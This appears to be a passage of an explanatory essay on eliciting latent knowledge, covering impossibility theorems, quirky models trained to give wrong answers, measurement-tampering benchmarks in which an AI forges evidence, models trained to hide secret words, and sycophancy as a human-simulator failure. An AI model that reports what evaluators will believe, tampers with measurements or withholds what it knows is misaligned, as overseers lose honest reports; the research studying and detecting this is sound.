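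### What the theorems prove

In this framework, a solution to ELK is a training strategy that produces a robustly capable agent who answers honestly, even about things the developers can't observe. An evaluator marks the agent's answers during training. Because the evaluator need not be a person, Friedl and colleagues use the more general name "evaluation simulator" for what ARC calls the human simulator.

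One of their theorems is that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is a human simulator. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the true answer to a question is "no", but 80 per cent sure that the evaluator will mark "yes" as correct. Its expected reward is 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", so an agent that maximises its reward says "yes". Random mistakes needn't have this effect. If the evaluator marks one answer in ten wrongly and nobody can predict which, an agent that is sure of the truth still expects a reward of 0.9 for telling it and 0.1 for lying.

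ARC had already said that labelling errors would favour the human simulator, and this theorem proves it. But it counts an agent as honest only if all its answers are honest, so an agent that copies one rare mistake and tells the truth about everything else is dishonest. Christiano and colleagues expected a good strategy to tolerate some errors, and the theorem doesn't show how far the dishonesty would spread.

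The impossibility theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training. The proof has four steps:

1. Because the evaluator is always right in training, an agent that says what is true and one that says what the evaluator will believe both earn the highest possible reward.
2. In some situation outside training, the evaluator would be wrong.
3. There is an agent that says what the evaluator will believe in every situation. It is perfect in training and dishonest in the situation where the evaluator is wrong.
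4. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce this one.

For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of pieces of code as right or wrong. A model trained on these labels could learn to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. These two models would differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

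This is a more general form of the baseline's defeat, and it applies whatever data the developers collect, as long as the evaluator can still be wrong about something. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the world, so sunshine is a node in the agent's model just as it is in ours. The training tie therefore doesn't depend on alien concepts, and a model that thinks exactly as we do could fail in the same way.

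### How much the theorem settles

The proof depends mostly on the assumption that the training strategy is "indifferent" between two agents, meaning that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either one. Given this assumption, the conclusion isn't surprising, because nobody can promise an honest agent without ruling out the dishonest one. The theorem makes ARC's burden of proof precise, but it doesn't help us estimate how often training would go wrong, since it would hold even if the dishonest agent turned up only once in a million training runs.

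A builder can therefore escape the theorem by learning more about training. Friedl and colleagues give the simple example of training until the agent reaches some level of capability. This strategy isn't indifferent, because it favours agents that reach that level over agents that don't. A regulariser known to favour the direct translator would break the indifference in the same way.

In the rounds with regularisers, the breaker usually relied on translation getting harder as the predictor grows, which the theorem doesn't model. Its agents share our variables, so they have nothing to translate, and they always make the best possible use of what they know, however much computation that takes. The theorems prove two points ARC had argued informally, the tie in training and the effect of labelling errors, but the arguments that defeated the more promising strategies remain informal.

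The proof about learnable mistakes also holds only if the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. It therefore doesn't cover an owner who acts on the reporter's answers during training, for instance by rejecting plans, because this changes what the reporter sees next.

Friedl and colleagues explain why economic mechanisms that reward honesty aren't enough to keep a trained model honest. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, your best bid is exactly what the object is worth to you. Bidders are honest because of what they will receive, and the auctioneer has to hand over the object, but a trained model has to keep answering honestly when it no longer gets any reward for its answers.

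### Would a safe reporter have to know our values?

Alex Flint and colleagues had tried another route to an impossibility proof in 2022. In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, they supposed that somebody had solved ontology identification, and looked for an absurd consequence. Their imagined solution trains a reporter on an "easy set" of questions that people can answer perfectly. It guarantees that the reporter never wrongly answers "yes", although it may wrongly answer "no". It also guarantees that the reporter answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

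Together, these guarantees are much stronger than they look. Every new "yes" must be correct, so the builder can add that case to the easy set, train another predictor and reporter that will answer at least one more case, and then repeat the process. If the builder can always find a predictor that computes something useful about the remaining cases, the process continues until the reporters answer every case correctly.

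Flint and colleagues found this hard to believe, because the right answer in a strange case can depend on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image. All its organs work perfectly, but it can't digest any food on Earth, so it will starve. If the owner asks only whether the dog will be healthy, "yes" would be a disastrous answer. A diamond turned into its mirror image is still a diamond, and its owner wouldn't mind. The reporter seems to need to know what we want from dogs and diamonds to extend the two concepts correctly, or even to know when to stop extending them. The training data contained only objective questions, so it is unclear how the reporter could have learned this.

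They didn't find a formal contradiction, and they said so. Commenters attacked several steps:

- No real reporter is certain. If each new answer has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that a thousand of them are all right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. One of the authors agreed that the safety guarantee probably had to be weaker. The author suggested combining reporters that use different sensors, but a commenter replied that no two sets of sensor data are completely independent.
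- The process can't create information. If the final answers are correct, the original data must already have been enough to determine them. The author accepted this and said that the real question was how much a narrow dataset contains.
- A reporter could answer "ambiguous" about the strangest cases and still be useful. The owner could then choose a plan in which the diamond is clearly safe.

The last objection is the most damaging if the argument is meant to apply to ARC's problem, because ARC never asked for answers in disputed cases. The mirror-image dog is a problem only if the reporter has to decide what "healthy" means when we haven't decided ourselves. The author replied that recognising such cases also takes knowledge of our values, which may be true for dogs but seems less of a problem for stolen diamonds.

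One commenter proposed a simpler proof. Suppose two worlds have the same answers on the easy set but different answers to some harder question. Training on the easy set gives a reporter no way to distinguish the two worlds, so a safe reporter can never answer "yes" to the harder question. The author objected that the same argument would show that a classifier can't learn to tell cats from dogs. Classifiers do learn this, because their training favours some ways of generalising over others. To find out whether a reporter's training favours honesty, we have to study the training itself.

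### When must two models share a concept?

A more recent theorem favours the builder. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. In the theorem, Alice and Bob have models of the world that give the same probabilities for two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model has a hidden variable that explains the connection between the observations: once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice can guarantee that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's if and only if the value of hers can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

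For example, suppose two cameras film the same coin, each with its own random interference. Alice's hidden variable is which side of the coin is up, and either picture is enough to show it. If Bob's variable didn't determine which side is up, he could know its value and still use heads in one picture to predict heads in the other. But his variable has to explain the connection between the pictures completely, so it must determine which side is up, even if he thinks entirely in terms of atoms.

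In the breaker's most worrying mismatch, the predictor's concepts don't look like concepts to us at all. *Natural Latents* shows that some of our concepts would have counterparts even in that predictor. But ARC had already granted that a true translation exists, and the breaker won by supposing that training would select something else. The paper's theorem doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be or show that training would find it.

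The condition also fails when the SmartVault's owner most needs it to hold. A convincing fake on the pedestal looks the same on each camera as the real diamond. Nobody could tell from either picture whether the diamond is gone, so the theorem offers no guarantee about that.

### Looking for the truth in models trained to be wrong

Experiments can't settle what happens in the worst case, because even if a method works on a current model, the breaker can still tell a story about a stronger model on which it fails. Finding a human simulator that arose in ordinary training would be more informative than such a success.

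Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that can give the right answer but don't always do so. They trained separate copies of eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which made 96 models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the question contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For instance, when "Bob" appeared in an addition question, the model was trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 41 = 74.

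Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones, where the model's own answers were wrong. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, which makes it a very basic reporter. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

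The best probe scored 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth with Alice's questions scored 0.87. The share of the gap that the best probe recovered was therefore about

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

or 75 per cent with unrounded figures. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89 per cent.

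This experiment tests the training tie directly. On Alice's questions, a probe that tracks the truth and a probe that tracks the model's upcoming answer fit the labels equally well. Bob's questions distinguish them. Trained on the same labels, probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's answer. This is the same sort of failure as a human simulator, though the probe copies the model's false answer rather than the belief of a person watching.

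Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe on the training questions. This rule needs no labels for the untrusted cases, so an overseer could use it in practice. They adopted it because they and others had noticed that middle layers generalise better, but there is no guarantee that this will hold in the next model.

They also tried a method that resembles ARC's consistency checks. Without using truth labels, it looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about one. This method rarely followed the model's false answers, but it wasn't very accurate and recovered only 54 per cent of the gap. When they trained it on all the questions, not just Alice's easy ones, the figure fell to 15 per cent. The consistency check favoured true answers here, as ARC had hoped, but this simplest version was too weak to be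 much use by itself.

The share of the gap that probes recovered rose with the capability of the original model, whereas we would expect it to fall if translation got harder as models grew. But the breaker's story is about concepts that people don't have. These questions were about things like arithmetic, cities and product reviews, and a 12-billion-parameter model that adds numbers has no unfamiliar concepts to translate.

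The design also ensured that the truth was there to find. Each model had to work out the right answer for Alice, and it could do the same for Bob before giving the wrong one. A probe that Mallen and colleagues trained with correct labels on Bob's questions recovered 98 per cent of the gap. ARC's predictor, by contrast, only has to forecast footage and never has to state the truth, so a simple, readable signal for "the diamond is gone" might never form.

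In the same experiment, an anomaly detector trained only on Alice's easy questions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston and colleagues later failed to find a detector that worked across all models and tasks, which suggests that this result depended partly on the set-up.

### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) implements a version of the SmartVault in code, as a Python list that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and then three measurements check the shine of the vault's shiniest object, the hardness of its hardest object, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector alters the vault so that it always reports a high shine and prints "Diamond". The robber then replaces the diamond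 with an equally hard rock, and all three measurements are still positive.

The training data contain 5,000 trusted cases, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted cases. In 10 per cent of the untrusted cases, all three measurements are positive but the diamond is missing. The model learns to predict the measurements, and the detector then has to separate real successes from fake ones without any labels to distinguish them. Roger and colleagues built three more datasets the same way. In one, an AI has to meet a profit target and may decide to forge the evidence, for example with a copy of the bank's website.

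| Dataset | What the measurements check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Three ways for an auditor to confirm an AI's profits | Three techniques beat the baselines but stayed far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three features of a revised text that indirectly show whether the original met some condition | Two techniques beat the baselines but stayed well short of the ceiling |
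| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | No technique closed much of the gap |

The ceiling is the performance of a model trained on the true labels. On the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues say in their main text that no technique came close to it, but in their summary they say four did, so it is safer to conclude only that the techniques helped.

One simple baseline is ARC's own, which is to train a detector on the trusted cases and hope it generalizes. It scored well below the ceiling on these datasets, so the breaker was right that labels from easy cases don't reliably produce a detector of the truth. On the stories, some detectors trained only on trusted cases did worse than guessing, ranking fake successes above real ones. A pure human simulator would do no worse than guessing, because everything an observer can see looks equally good in both cases. These detectors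 had picked up some other feature that happened to favor the fake successes.

One technique shows which of the breaker's assumptions matter in practice. It trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, on the assumption that disagreement means something like tampering happened, and then applies the probe to cases where they agree. The technique was the best on the stories and clearly beat the baselines on the text dataset. It can work only if complete tampering resembles tampering that partly failed. ARC told contest entrants not to rely on this resemblance, and Christiano had described an AI whose plan leaves no partial failures.

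Roger and colleagues put partial failures of this kind into about 15 per cent of the untrusted diamond cases, and they wrote the tampering by hand. Tampering by a planner that searched for whatever fooled the detector would be harder to detect, but the benchmark has no such planner. Detection was harder on the two datasets without strong evidence from failed tampering, which fits the breaker's assumption. But the models also had trouble predicting the measurements in those datasets, and a detector can't recover knowledge that the model doesn't have.

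### Secrets

More recently, researchers have trained models to withhold information from the person questioning them. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a game based on Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word appears neither in the prompt nor in the training data, so the model must have inferred it from the hints it learned to give.

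Cywiński and colleagues tried to discover the word both by questioning the model and by looking inside it. Their tools for looking inside included the logit lens, which shows what word the model would produce if it stopped partway through its layers, and the sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Both approaches worked. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended the test to three families of models, including one whose secret is the user's gender. Both kinds of technique again helped auditors find the secrets.

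These results are evidence against the pessimistic view that a model's hidden knowledge can't be recovered, but they are less relevant to the breaker's stories. In these experiments, the secret is an ordinary human word or fact that an auditor would recognise immediately, and the experimenters know the right answer, so they can tell which techniques work. In the SmartVault, the best possible tampering leaves nothing for an observer to notice, and the owner has no answer key. The success of plain questioning also suggests that these models are not very good at keeping secrets.

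*Split Personality Training* (2026) is closer to ARC's idea of a reporter than methods that train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activity. It trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, building on earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models can. This could make direct translation easier, since the persona has access to the model's own concepts. But people still have to decide which reports to reward, and a persona that says what those people will believe earns the same reward as one that says what the model knows, wherever those people are right.

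### Has anyone found a human simulator?

ELK is a real problem only if models know things that they don't report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) collects evidence that they do. Language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and larger models do this better. Researchers can also predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement it produces is true, even when the text is misleading. This evidence supports the part of ARC's picture that the builder and the breaker agreed on, but it doesn't show which reporter training would select.

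An assistant that agrees with its user's mistakes is the closest thing to a human simulator in ordinary use. Mallen and colleagues describe this as a common fault of modern AI assistants and attribute it to overreliance on human feedback. We would expect this from Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes. If people reward answers that match a misconception, and the model can tell who holds it, the model gets more reward for repeating the misconception than for correcting it.

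So the version of the breaker's story in which the labels contain errors looks realistic. The stronger version, in which every label is correct and the model still learns to imitate the people who wrote them, has less support. Late-layer probes on the quirky models showed something similar on a small scale, but Mallen and colleagues had deliberately trained those models to give false answers, and probes on the middle layers usually gave the true ones.

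*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a method that could help settle this. It trains a model on the judgements of evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each evaluator is. Users then ask the model for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. A similar idea lost in ARC's contest because the model might learn to imitate a slightly better evaluator instead of an ideal one.

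Researchers could distinguish the two outcomes by choosing questions whose answers they know, training the model only with evaluators who fail on the hardest of them, and then asking it for the ideal evaluator's answer. If the model had learned to report the truth, it would be right wherever it knew the answer. If it had learned to imitate a slightly better evaluator, it would do well on questions just beyond the best training evaluator's ability but make the slightly better evaluator's mistakes on harder ones, even where a probe could still find the right answer inside the model.
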